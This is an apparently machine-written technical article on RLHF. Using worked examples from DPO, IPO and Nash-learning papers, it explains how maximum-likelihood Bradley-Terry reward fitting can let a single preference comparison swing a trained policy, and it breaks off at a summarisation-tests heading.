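# How a single comparison can change a policy trained on a Bradley-Terry reward model

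## From human comparisons to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good response but most people can say which of two they like better. In each comparison, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Developers fit a numerical score, the reward, to many comparisons, and then adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The method became famous with the release of ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists it alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. In many popular public datasets, another language model picks the winner instead of a human.

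Under some conditions, adding, removing or reversing a single comparison can take the trained model from nearly always giving one response to nearly always giving a different one, even though training sets contain many comparisons. Explaining how this happens requires the formulas for the two stages of training.

### Fitting the rewards

The usual link between rewards and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Each response has a reward r, and the probability that response a wins a comparison with response b is

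P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 5 gives it a 99.3% chance. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves every probability unchanged, because only the gap matters. Inverting the formula converts a winning probability p into a reward gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds. The log-odds change slowly around p = 0.5 and steeply near 1, and they have no upper limit.

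Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. In practice developers minimise an equivalent quantity, the cross-entropy loss:

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

with one term for each comparison.

Suppose raters compare responses a and b ten times and a wins seven. Write g for the gap r(a) − r(b). The loss is then −7 log σ(g) − 3 log σ(−g). Each win for a pushes g up with a force of 1 − σ(g), and each win for b pushes it down with a force of σ(g). The pushes balance when 7(1 − σ(g)) = 3σ(g), which happens at σ(g) = 0.7. So the fitted model reproduces the observed win rate exactly, and the reward gap is ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. (Had a won all ten, nothing would push back and the gap would grow without end.)

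With more than two responses, the rewards learned from some pairs also predict the results of others. Suppose a beats b in seven comparisons out of ten, and b beats a third response, c, in seven out of ten. The two reward gaps add up to about 1.69, so the model predicts that a would beat c 84% of the time, even though no rater has compared them. The central assumption of the Bradley-Terry model is that reward gaps add in this way, which is why a comparison between two responses can also change how the model ranks one of them against others.

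The arithmetic so far is tabular. Every response has its own free reward, so a comparison can affect only the responses to its own prompt. Developers build real reward models by taking a language model and adding a small layer that outputs one number. The same weights then score every response to every prompt, so adjusting them for one comparison shifts other scores too. For this reason, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out, the classical theory that statisticians developed for tournament players does not carry over directly. Real data also contain far fewer than ten judgements per pair. When possible responses far outnumber comparisons, many responses will appear only once.

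### From rewards to response probabilities

A policy π assigns a probability π(y) to each possible response y to a prompt. Preference training starts from a reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before this stage, and looks for the policy that maximises

(average reward of responses drawn from π) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The number τ (many papers write β) sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy, so a small τ permits large departures. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among the kinds of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

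This problem has an exact solution:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ).

To prove this, let π* be the policy on the right-hand side, after dividing by the sum Z that makes its probabilities add up to 1. When we collect the terms of the objective under one logarithm, the objective becomes −τ · KL(π ‖ π*) + τ ln Z. The last term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the maximum is at π = π*.

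For any two responses the formula gives a simple ratio:

π(a)/π(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/τ).

If a wins seven of ten comparisons with b and the reference policy gives each response half the probability, the ratio at τ = 1 is 7/3. The trained model then gives response a 70% of the time, the same share as in the raters' picks. At τ = 0.1 the exponent is ten times larger, so the ratio becomes (7/3)^10 ≈ 4,784 and the model gives response a 99.98% of the time. The raters' preference and the reward fit are the same in both cases. As τ goes to 0, the policy approaches always giving the top-scored response, however small its lead.

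The result also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy gives a 1% of the time and b 99%, training at τ = 1 raises the probability of a to 2.3%, while training at τ = 0.1 raises it to about 98%.

All these figures describe the exact optimum. The reinforcement learning algorithms that developers run in practice only approximate it.

### DPO, IPO, preference models and Nash policies

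Several later methods change one or both of the two stages.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. It rests on the fact that the policy formula also works in reverse: given a policy, the rewards for which it is optimal are r(y) = τ ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only gaps, so the constant cancels. Substituting this expression into the cross-entropy loss gives a loss in terms of the policy alone:

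−Σ log σ( τ ln[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − τ ln[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)] ).

DPO therefore still makes the Bradley-Terry assumption. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO has the same optimal policy as the two-stage procedure whenever the loss has a finite minimum. On the seven-in-ten pair, DPO gives 70% and 99.98%, as before. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant.

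Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Azar and colleagues, keeps the KL penalty but replaces the log-odds of winning with the probability of winning. In the policy formula, r(y) becomes the average probability that y beats a response drawn from the policy that generated the data. If that policy produces a and b equally often in the running example, and a response has an even chance against itself, then a scores (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6 and b scores 0.4. The gap is 0.2, so the IPO policy produces response a 55% of the time at τ = 1 and 88% at τ = 0.1. In practice, IPO trains on individual comparisons without estimating these averages. For each comparison, it penalises the squared distance between 1/(2τ) and the shift in the log-ratio ln(π(winner)/π(loser)) from its value under the reference policy. In the example, seven comparisons pull the shift in ln(π(a)/π(b)) towards +1/(2τ) and three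 pull it towards −1/(2τ), which averages out to the same 0.2/τ.

The same τ does not regularise IPO and DPO equally strongly. The slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, so if the Bradley-Terry model holds, IPO's gap between two responses is at most a quarter of the reward gap. For that reason alone, an IPO policy will look more strongly regularised than a DPO policy at equal τ.

A preference model takes two responses and returns the probability that a rater picks the first, without scoring either one separately. The only constraint is that the probabilities for the two orders sum to 1, so if it returns 0.7 for a against b, it must return 0.3 for b against a. It can therefore represent a cycle in which a usually beats b, b usually beats c and c usually beats a, which no set of rewards can do. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) suggest starting with a language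 model prompted to choose between two answers, then training it further on human comparisons.

Without scores there may be no "best" response to aim for, so Munos and colleagues aim for a Nash policy, a term from game theory. Two players each choose a policy, each policy produces a response, and the preference model gives the chance that the first response wins. A Nash policy is one that no other policy beats more than half the time:

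π* = arg max over π of (min over π′ of P(π beats π′)).

The Nash policy always gives response a for the seven-in-ten pair. When three equally strong preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, it gives each response a third of the time. Munos and colleagues also define a version with a KL penalty and prove that it has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

### What "instability" means here

People use the word for at least three different problems, and a method can do well on one of them and badly on another.

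To test the effect of one training comparison, a researcher adds, removes or reverses it, refits the reward model, repeats the policy optimisation and measures how far the policy has moved. The closest published work is on leaderboards. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) defines a Bradley-Terry ranking of models as robust at level α if dropping a fraction α of the comparisons cannot change the set of top-k models. The test uses an approximation to search for an influential subset, drops it, refits the ranking and checks the result. Both this test and the claim about policies concern the worst case, so showing that some comparison can overturn a result does not show that a randomly chosen one is likely to.

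A separate problem arises when the developers sample different responses for comparison. Munos and colleagues show that, even with unlimited data, the fitted reward depends on the policy that produced the responses, unless the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly. An ideal preference model does not depend on that policy, though they concede that one trained on finite data may. Their result concerns the whole distribution of responses and does not establish what a single altered judgement would do.

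Rewording a response without changing its meaning can also sharply shift the score that a trained reward model gives it. The training data and fitted weights stay fixed when this happens, so this sensitivity doesn't directly show how much one comparison matters.

The effect of changing one training comparison depends on whether we measure how far the policy moves or how much worse it gets. Suppose a beats b in six comparisons out of eleven. Reversing one of a's wins leaves it with five, and the reward gap goes from +0.18 to −0.18. If the reference policy chooses a and b equally often, the trained policy's share of a falls from 86% to 14% at τ = 0.1, and at τ = 0.01 the policy switches from almost always choosing a to almost always choosing b. This switch makes the policy hardly any worse if raters at large are split about evenly, but clearly worse if they prefer a seven times in ten and the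 eleven judgements understated that preference by chance.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, constructed a case in which the loss of true reward is as large as possible. There are three responses, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare responses 1 and 2 a thousand times, and responses 1 and 3 once. With probability 0.27, response 3 wins that single comparison. A policy that fully maximizes the fitted reward then always gives response 3, whose true reward is 0.

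Zhu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy loss is the wrong tool for fitting the reward model when some responses have very few comparisons, and they would fix the problem at that step. Azar and colleagues and Munos and colleagues would instead optimise the preferences directly, without converting them into unbounded rewards. Ordinary practice may also already keep the problem small, since developers regularise their reward models and, Lambert reports, usually make only one pass over the data. These views differ on how far one comparison can move a fit, whether preference-based methods are more stable on the same data, and what happens in experiments on real comparisons.

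## The case that maximum-likelihood fitting is at fault

The standard way to train a reward model, which Lambert calls canonical, is to use maximum likelihood to fit scores that have no upper or lower limit. Zhu and colleagues trace the instability to this step. Azar and colleagues reach a related diagnosis by working out the optimal policy when the recorded comparisons happen to be unanimous.

### The 1,000-to-1 dataset

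Responses 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so response 1 beats either of the others with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. In 1,000 comparisons with response 2, response 1 wins about 731. The fitted gap r(1) − r(2) is then ln(731/269) ≈ 1, which matches the true gap.

Responses 1 and 3 meet once. With probability 0.27 response 3 wins, and then only one term of the loss involves its reward:

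−log σ(G), where G = r(3) − r(1).

This term equals 0.69 at G = 0, 0.049 at G = 3 and 0.00005 at G = 10. It keeps falling as G grows and never reaches 0, so no finite G minimises it. Response 3 never lost a comparison, so no other term limits its reward, and the fitted reward grows without bound. Because reward gaps add, response 3 also ends up infinitely far above response 2, although no rater compared the two.

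In the optimal policy, π(3)/π(1) is proportional to exp(G/τ), so it goes to infinity as G does, for every τ and any reference policy that gives response 3 nonzero probability. In this limit, the optimal policy therefore gives only response 3, whose true reward is 0.

If response 1 wins the lone comparison instead, G goes to minus infinity and the policy never gives response 3. If the reference probabilities are equal and τ = 1, the policy gives response 1 with probability 73% and response 2 with probability 27%. Reversing one comparison out of 1,001 therefore produces a policy that shares no responses with the original. The error in the fitted gap is again infinite, but it does no harm here because response 3 is worse than response 1. If response 3 had been the best of the three, losing that one comparison by chance would have excluded it completely.

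A single win is weak evidence, because it is only 2.7 times as probable if response 3 is one unit of reward better than response 1 as if it is one unit worse. It also barely distinguishes one large gap from another, since response 3 would win 95% of the time at G = 3 and 99.995% at G = 10. At τ = 1, however, the policy ratios for those two gaps differ by a factor of about 1,100. Maximum likelihood always selects the larger gap because it fits very slightly better. It produces a single number with no margin of error, which policy optimisation then treats as exact.

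### How often the fit fails

Zhu and colleagues extend the example to datasets of any size. The true rewards stay at 1, 0 and 0. Each of n comparisons independently pairs responses 1 and 2 with probability 1 − 1/n, and responses 1 and 3 with probability 1/n. However large n is, the rare pair comes up once on average. It comes up exactly once with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 0.36, and response 3 wins that comparison with probability above 0.26. The probability that both happen is therefore above 0.09.

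Their Theorem 2.2 shows that for any n above 500, there is a three-response problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the expected cross-entropy loss on new comparisons is higher for the fitted rewards than for the true rewards by an arbitrarily large margin. Corollary 2.3 uses the same construction to show that, with probability at least 0.09, a policy that maximises the fitted reward without a KL penalty falls short of the best true reward by at least 1, which is the full gap between the best and worst responses in this problem.

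The figure of 0.09 is a lower bound because the proof counts only datasets in which the rare pair appears exactly once. For large n, the number of times the pair appears is approximately Poisson with mean 1, which gives the following breakdown.

| Comparisons of responses 1 and 3 | Share of datasets | Fitted reward of response 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | Undetermined |
| Response 1 wins all | 40% | Minus infinity |
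| Response 3 wins all | 11% | Plus infinity |
| Each wins at least one | 12% | Finite |

Zhu and colleagues note that with more responses, the probability of failure can come close to 1. If there are 20 rare responses and each is compared with response 1 once on average, then in about 91% of datasets at least one of them will win all its comparisons and get an infinite reward. Having many rare responses is closer to the situation with language models.

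The damage to the policy can have little effect on the loss, because the rare pair has a weight of only 1/n in the expected loss on new comparisons. With n = 1,001, a fitted gap of G = 10 raises that loss from 0.582 to 0.589, but at τ = 1 and with equal reference probabilities, the policy already gives response 3 more than 99.9% of the time. A developer who monitored only the average loss on held-out comparisons would probably miss the damage.

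Corollary 2.3 supports this view less strongly than it first appears to. Without a KL penalty, any fitting method that ranked response 3 first after its one win would produce the same bad policy, even if all its rewards were finite. The shortage of data on response 3 and the lack of a penalty are therefore partly to blame. With a penalty, the infinite reward is itself harmful, because a modest lead in reward would have left the policy near the reference. Zhu and colleagues study two remedies, pessimistic estimates and data smoothing, both meant to limit the rewards of rarely compared responses.

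Zhu and colleagues also simulated the hard case, with 60 comparisons and either 10 or 20 responses. The maximum-likelihood rewards overfitted, and policies trained on them performed worse when the KL penalty was weak. They used one random seed and acknowledge that the result depends heavily on the sampled comparisons, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is.

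### Two responses and a few comparisons

Azar and colleagues give an example with only two responses, a and b. If raters always prefer a to b, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap between them. The policy formula then gives b a probability of 0 whatever the value of τ, so the KL penalty has no effect.

Comparisons can be unanimous even when raters disagree. If raters prefer a to b 80% of the time, three comparisons all favour a with probability 0.8³ ≈ 51%, five with probability 33%, and ten with probability 11%. A single comparison is always unanimous, and 20% of the time it wrongly favours b. Whenever the comparisons are unanimous, the optimal policy never gives the losing response.

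The effect is greatest when τ is large. With τ = 10 and a reference policy that gives a and b equally often, a reward model that matched the true preference of 80% would lead the trained policy to give a in 53% of cases, so the penalty would keep it close to the reference. But if a wins all five comparisons, the fitted reward gap is infinite and the policy always gives a. If a sixth comparison goes to b, the gap drops to ln 5 ≈ 1.6 and the share of a falls to 54%.

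Azar and colleagues expect this overfitting to be a substantial problem for language models because there are so many prompts and responses. They direct the criticism mainly at DPO, since a separately trained reward model usually doesn't come close to assigning infinite rewards.

### The log-odds transform

Zhu and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, while Azar and colleagues blame the conversion of preferences into log-odds. These are the same fault when no other comparisons affect the pair of responses, because the reward gap that minimises the cross-entropy is then the log-odds of the observed win rate.

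Azar and colleagues isolate the transform by defining a general objective. The policy maximises the average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) minus the usual KL penalty, where Ψ is a non-decreasing function, y comes from the policy, and y′ comes from the policy that generated the data. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and Ψ(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), then Ψ(P(y beats y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant. Maximising reward, as RLHF and DPO both do, is therefore the same as maximising the average log-odds of winning.

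The slope of the log-odds is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5, about 101 at p = 0.99, and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to its score, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. It is hard to see why a developer would want the second improvement to count for more than five times as much as the first. IPO avoids this by using the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1, instead of the log-odds.

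The slope also determines the effect of one comparison. Reversing one of k results changes the observed win rate by 1/k and the log-odds by roughly 1/(k·p(1 − p)), which is small for large k only if the win rate stays away from 0 and 1. A response that wins 999 of 1,000 comparisons has a reward lead of 6.9, and one that wins all 1,000 has an infinite lead. So even a well-sampled pair can have an unstable reward gap, although the policy often changes little. With an even reference and τ = 1, the policy chooses the winner 99.9% of the time in the first case and 100% in the second. At τ = 10, however, it chooses the winner 67% of the time in the first case and 100% in the second.

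Extreme win rates can also affect the predictions for other pairs. Suppose a and c each beat b 99% of the time, so the model predicts that a will beat c 50% of the time. If a's win rate against b rises to 99.9%, that prediction rises to 91%. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that this sensitivity has no upper limit under the Bradley-Terry model. It also finds that models for ranking three or more items are more robust.

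### When the fitted rewards are finite

Statisticians knew about infinite scores long before language models. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed the model now called Bradley-Terry in 1928 to rate chess players who had not all played each other equally often. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo spent the first half of his paper dividing tournaments into groups of players whose strengths the model can compare. Lester Ford, apparently unaware of Zermelo's work, rederived part of this in 1957 and gave a simple form of the condition for finite scores.

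The rewards have a unique finite fit exactly when, however the responses are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Equivalently, if an arrow runs from the winner to the loser of every comparison, there is a path along the arrows from every response to every other response. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) confirms that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a wide class of ways to fix the arbitrary constant in the rewards.

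Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives a short argument for why the condition is necessary. If group A won every comparison with group B, adding ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to every reward in group A makes the recorded results more probable, because it raises A's rewards relative to B's and leaves the gaps within each group the same. Since one can repeat this step forever, the likelihood has no maximum.

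In the 1,000-to-1 dataset, arrows run both ways between responses 1 and 2. The only other arrow runs from response 3 to response 1, so no chain of wins leads to response 3. If response 1 had won that comparison instead, no chain would lead out of response 3. The condition fails in both cases. A finite fit requires every response to have at least one win and one loss, so no finite fit exists if any response appears in only one comparison. A dataset with one comparison per prompt therefore has no finite tabular fit for any prompt.

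*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) shows what happens when the condition fails. If chains of wins run both ways between two responses, their fitted gap is finite. If chains run only one way, the response at the start of the chain has a fitted probability of 1 of beating the other. If no chain runs in either direction, the data do not constrain the probability. So responses 1 and 2 keep their gap of about 1, and response 3 has a fitted probability of 1 of beating either of them. If a fourth response had also beaten response 1 in its only comparison, the data would not determine which of responses 3 and 4 ranked higher, or how the optimal policy should divide its probability between them.

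One more comparison can repair the fit. If response 3 is compared with response 2 and loses, the wins form a loop from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1, so the condition holds. With r(1) = 1 and r(2) = 0 fixed by their thousand comparisons, the likelihood is greatest when 1 − σ(r(3) − 1) = σ(r(3)), which gives r(3) = 0.5. At τ = 0.1, with equal reference probabilities, the policy goes from always giving response 3 to giving response 1 more than 99% of the time.

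### Fixed frequencies and growing datasets

Maximum likelihood does recover the true rewards as the number of comparisons, n, grows, if each pair keeps a fixed share of the data (Zhu and colleagues, Theorem 2.1). The comparisons must also link all the responses, and the raters must follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the rare pair keeps its share of one comparison in 1,001, a dataset of 100,000 will contain about 100 comparisons of that pair. The chance that response 3 wins even the first ten is about two in a million. Theorem 2.2 instead sets the rare pair's frequency to 1/n, so its expected number of comparisons does not grow with the dataset.

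*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a bound on how likely the problem is to disappear as raters make more comparisons. If they compare each pair at least L times, a finite fit exists with probability at least 1 − m(m − 1)(κ/(1 + κ))^L, where m is the number of responses and κ is e raised to the largest true reward gap. For three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, sixteen comparisons per pair make this probability at least 96%.

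A finite fit is harder to guarantee when there are many responses and raters compare only some of the pairs. In *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, Bong and Rinaldo (2021) measure how well the comparisons connect the responses. They weight each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response beats the other, so lopsided comparisons count for little. For 1,000 responses, their theorem limits the chance of no finite fit to about 6%, but its condition can hold only if every response takes part in more than 55 comparisons. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and some sparser datasets will also have finite fits.

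Convergence also depends on whether the annotators agree. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) points out that with a single annotator, the fit converges to that person's rewards. With several annotators who disagree, no RLHF algorithm can recover the average reward for every possible population, even from unlimited comparisons, so that failure isn't caused by maximum likelihood.

The failure that Zhu and colleagues describe therefore occurs with rare pairs and with pairs on which raters almost never disagree. They built the hard case to imitate settings with about as many comparisons as rewards to fit, where some responses get far fewer comparisons than others. When developers enlarge a dataset by adding new prompts and responses, the number of comparisons per response stays about the same, and the frequency of any given pair shrinks roughly as 1/n. That is much closer to the assumption behind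 Theorem 2.2 than to the one behind Theorem 2.1. However, both theorems assume tabular rewards fitted to the optimum, and the reward models that developers train usually meet neither condition.

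## The case for working with preferences instead of rewards

IPO and Nash learning both replace unbounded rewards with preference probabilities. IPO trains the policy to win against the fixed policy that generated the data, while Nash learning trains it to win at least half the time against any policy. Everyone who worked on IPO also worked on Nash learning, so the main evidence comes from one research group, mostly at Google DeepMind.

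### A limit on how far training can go

Let s(y) = ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of response y. Let w(y) be the average probability that y beats a response from the data-generating policy. For any two responses, the optimal IPO policy satisfies

s(a) − s(b) = (w(a) − w(b))/τ.

Both win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the right-hand side never exceeds 1/τ. Training can therefore change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), which is about 2.7 at τ = 1 and 1.1 at τ = 10. This holds even if every rater agrees, so a large τ always keeps the policy close to the reference. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same reason for building on IPO: DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can outweigh the KL penalty.

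Munos and colleagues add that rewards can favour the wrong policy even when the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, ln 2 and ln 9, and the policy must give the worst response twice as often as the best, a restriction that a strong KL penalty can roughly impose. A two-to-one mixture of the worst and the best earns an average reward of 0.73, while always giving the middle response earns 0.69. Yet raters prefer the middle response to the mixture in 50 of 99 comparisons on average. The margin is tiny, but it shows that the policy with the highest average reward can differ from the one with the highest win rate.

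### Deriving the IPO loss

The win rates w(a) and w(b) are unknown. A developer could estimate them with a separate model and then run reinforcement learning, but Azar and colleagues found a loss that needs only the recorded comparisons.

They start from the squared error in the condition above, averaged over pairs y and y′ that the data-generating policy produces independently:

average of [s(y) − s(y′) − (w(y) − w(y′))/τ]².

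The next step is to replace w(y) − w(y′) with I, which is 1 if the rater picks y and 0 if the rater picks y′. For a single pair, the average of I is the probability that y beats y′, which usually differs from w(y) − w(y′), but the errors cancel over all pairs. After expanding the square, the only term that involves both the policy and the picks is the product of s(y) − s(y′) and I. On average, s(y)·I equals s(y)w(y), and s(y′)·I equals s(y′)(1 − w(y′)). Since y and y′ have the same distribution, the difference is the average of s(y)(2w(y) − 1). The original product, with w(y) − w(y′) in place of I, has the same average because w averages 1/2. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant.

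Each comparison enters the loss twice, once in each order. Write h for s(winner) − s(loser). In one order I = 1, so the target for h is 1/τ. In the other I = 0 and the target is 0. Averaging the two gives

½(h − 1/τ)² + ½h² = (h − 1/(2τ))² + constant,

so every comparison has a target of 1/(2τ).

Under DPO a win always pushes h up, though less strongly as h grows, whereas under IPO the push reverses once h passes 1/(2τ). If all comparisons between two responses favour response a, and the reference policy produces each response half the time, the IPO policy produces response a 51% of the time at τ = 10, 62% at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1. The DPO policy produces it 100% of the time at all three values of τ.

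Using one target for every comparison also has a drawback. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this weakens the training signal for pairs with a large true reward gap but strengthens it for pairs with a small one. If raters would split almost evenly over a pair but only one judges it, IPO pulls the policy towards that rater's choice as hard as if everyone agreed. Further judgements of the same pair would largely cancel out, but preference datasets rarely contain many.

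### DPO and IPO on small problems

Azar and colleagues compared the two losses on tabular problems with three responses, a, b and c. They trained a policy with each loss for 18,000 gradient steps and repeated every run with ten random seeds.

In the first dataset, a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, once each. After training, the DPO policy always chose a, at every τ tested. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when τ was larger. With a uniform reference policy, the exact solution to the IPO loss gives a, b and c probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% at τ = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at τ = 0.1.

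If c beats a instead, the three wins form a cycle. Azar and colleagues mention this dataset but report results only for the first one. By symmetry, training on the cycle with either DPO or IPO leaves the policy at the reference, which gives each response a probability of one third. Reversing one comparison therefore cuts the probability of a under DPO from 100% to 33% at any τ. Under IPO, the drop is much smaller at τ = 1, from 45% to 33%, but nearly as large at τ = 0.1, from 96% to 33%.

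In another experiment, Azar and colleagues report that DPO pushed the probability of a response that never wins, c, to zero at every τ, while IPO lowered it only gradually as τ fell. The dataset they print cannot produce this result. It contains one win for a over b and one for b over a, so both losses depend only on the ratio of a's probability to b's and leave c's undetermined. Their appendix describes the same problem for IPO when the data omit a response. The reported behaviour would make sense if c had lost at least once. With one added win for a over c, DPO reduces c's probability to zero, while IPO at τ = 1 leaves it at 23%.

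The last experiment had four responses. Response 1 beats response 2 in 99% of comparisons, 2 beats 3 in 75%, and 3 beats 1 in 75%. Response 4 beats each of the others in 75%. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured response 4 and DPO favoured response 1, which Azar and colleagues attribute to the lopsided 99% result. That explanation is doubtful because maximum-likelihood rewards rank responses by total win rate when raters compare every pair equally often. Response 4's win rates add up to 2.25 and response 1's to 1.49, so DPO's exact optimum would also favour response 4 if the reference policy gave every response the same probability. Uneven sampling or incomplete optimisation probably caused the difference. The first experiment is therefore the clearest evidence for IPO.

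### Playing against every policy

A policy that trains against a fixed opponent can learn to exploit that opponent's particular weaknesses. In Nash learning the opponent adapts as well. In the version with a KL penalty, a player's payoff is its chance of winning, minus τ times its own KL divergence from the reference policy, plus τ times its opponent's. At equilibrium,

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π)/τ).

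The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so an algorithm has to solve it iteratively. In Nash-MD, the algorithm Munos and colleagues propose, the policy repeatedly plays against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. They prove that it converges in the tabular case. The exponent lies between 0 and 1/τ, so the limit of e^(1/τ) holds here too.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, connected the two methods by showing that IPO has the same equilibrium if both responses in each comparison come from the current policy throughout training and a preference model judges them. They call this version online IPO.

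### Three types of rater

The game matters most when preferences form a cycle, which can happen even if every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Then two thirds prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites earlier studies that found cycles in real human preferences.

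Munos and colleagues use a slightly different example to argue that Nash policies are less sensitive to small changes in the mix of raters. There are three types of rater, and each has a firm preference about one pair of responses and is indifferent about the other two pairs. Type 1 always prefers response 2 to response 1, type 2 always prefers 1 to 3, and type 3 always prefers 3 to 2. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each.

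The probability that response 2 beats response 1 is all of type 1's share plus half of everyone else's, or (1/3 − ε) + ½(2/3 + ε) = 2/3 − ε/2. The same calculation for the other pairs gives the following win rates.

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | – | 1/3 + ε/2 | 2/3 + ε/4 | 1 + 3ε/4 |
| Response 2 | 2/3 − ε/2 | – | 1/3 − ε/4 | 1 − 3ε/4 |
| Response 3 | 1/3 − ε/4 | 2/3 + ε/4 | – | 1 |

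If raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards have the same order as the sums. Response 1 has the highest reward when ε is positive, and response 2 when ε is negative. A policy that maximises reward without a KL penalty therefore switches completely from one response to the other when ε changes sign.

In a three-way cycle, the Nash policy gives each response a probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two, where the margin is the win probability minus one half. The margins are 1/6 + ε/4 for 3 over 2, 1/6 + ε/4 for 1 over 3, and 1/6 − ε/2 for 2 over 1. They add up to 1/2, so doubling them gives probabilities of 1/3 + ε/2 for response 1, 1/3 + ε/2 for response 2, and 1/3 − ε for response 3. These probabilities change smoothly as ε passes through zero.

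With 99 raters of type 1 and 100 of each other type, the reward-maximising policy always gives response 1. Adding two more raters of type 1 makes it always give response 2. The same addition lowers the Nash policy's share of response 1 only from 33.4% to 33.2%.

Much of this contrast comes from leaving out the KL penalty. The reward gap between responses 1 and 2 is only about 2ε, or 0.004 here. At τ = 0.1 with a uniform reference policy, the reward-trained policy would lower the share of response 1 from 34.1% to 32.6%, a larger change than the Nash policy's but far from a complete switch. The Nash policy's smoothness also depends on the preference cycle. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, an unpenalised Nash policy always gives that response, so it can also jump when the majority changes.

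Oddly, adding more type 1 raters, who like response 2 best, makes the Nash policy give response 2 less often and response 3 more often.

### Which responses the raters saw

Munos and colleagues argue that rewards depend on sampling because the fitted Bradley-Terry model always matches each response's average win rate against the sampled responses. When the model cannot represent the true preferences, it gets some individual pairs wrong, and the errors cancel only in those averages. If developers sample one response of a badly fitted pair more often, that pair counts for more in the average, so the errors no longer cancel and the rewards have to change.

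Suppose the three types of rater are equally common, so that response 2 beats response 1, response 1 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 2, each two times in three. If developers sample the responses equally often, all three rewards are equal. If they sample response 2 twice as often as each of the others, the fitted rewards become about −0.17, 0 and 0.17 for responses 1, 2 and 3, because response 3 usually beats response 2 and response 1 usually loses to it. An unpenalised policy then always gives response 3. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, and collecting more data in the same way would not help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly describes pooled comparisons as producing a score that depends on the sampling scheme and the loss function and does not represent a neutral human preference.

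With unlimited data and a flexible enough preference model, oversampling response 2 leaves the estimated probabilities at 2/3 and 1/3. Munos and colleagues see a practical benefit for developers who collect new comparisons after each round of training, because they can keep extending one preference model instead of refitting a reward model to the new mix of responses.

With finite data, the accuracy of each probability depends on how many comparisons cover that pair or similar ones, so Munos and colleagues expect only that preference models will depend less on sampling than reward models do. In the tabular case, a pair compared only once gets an estimated probability of 0 or 1. This estimate is bounded, but it still gives the policy a much stronger signal than one judgement can support.

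### Tests on summarisation

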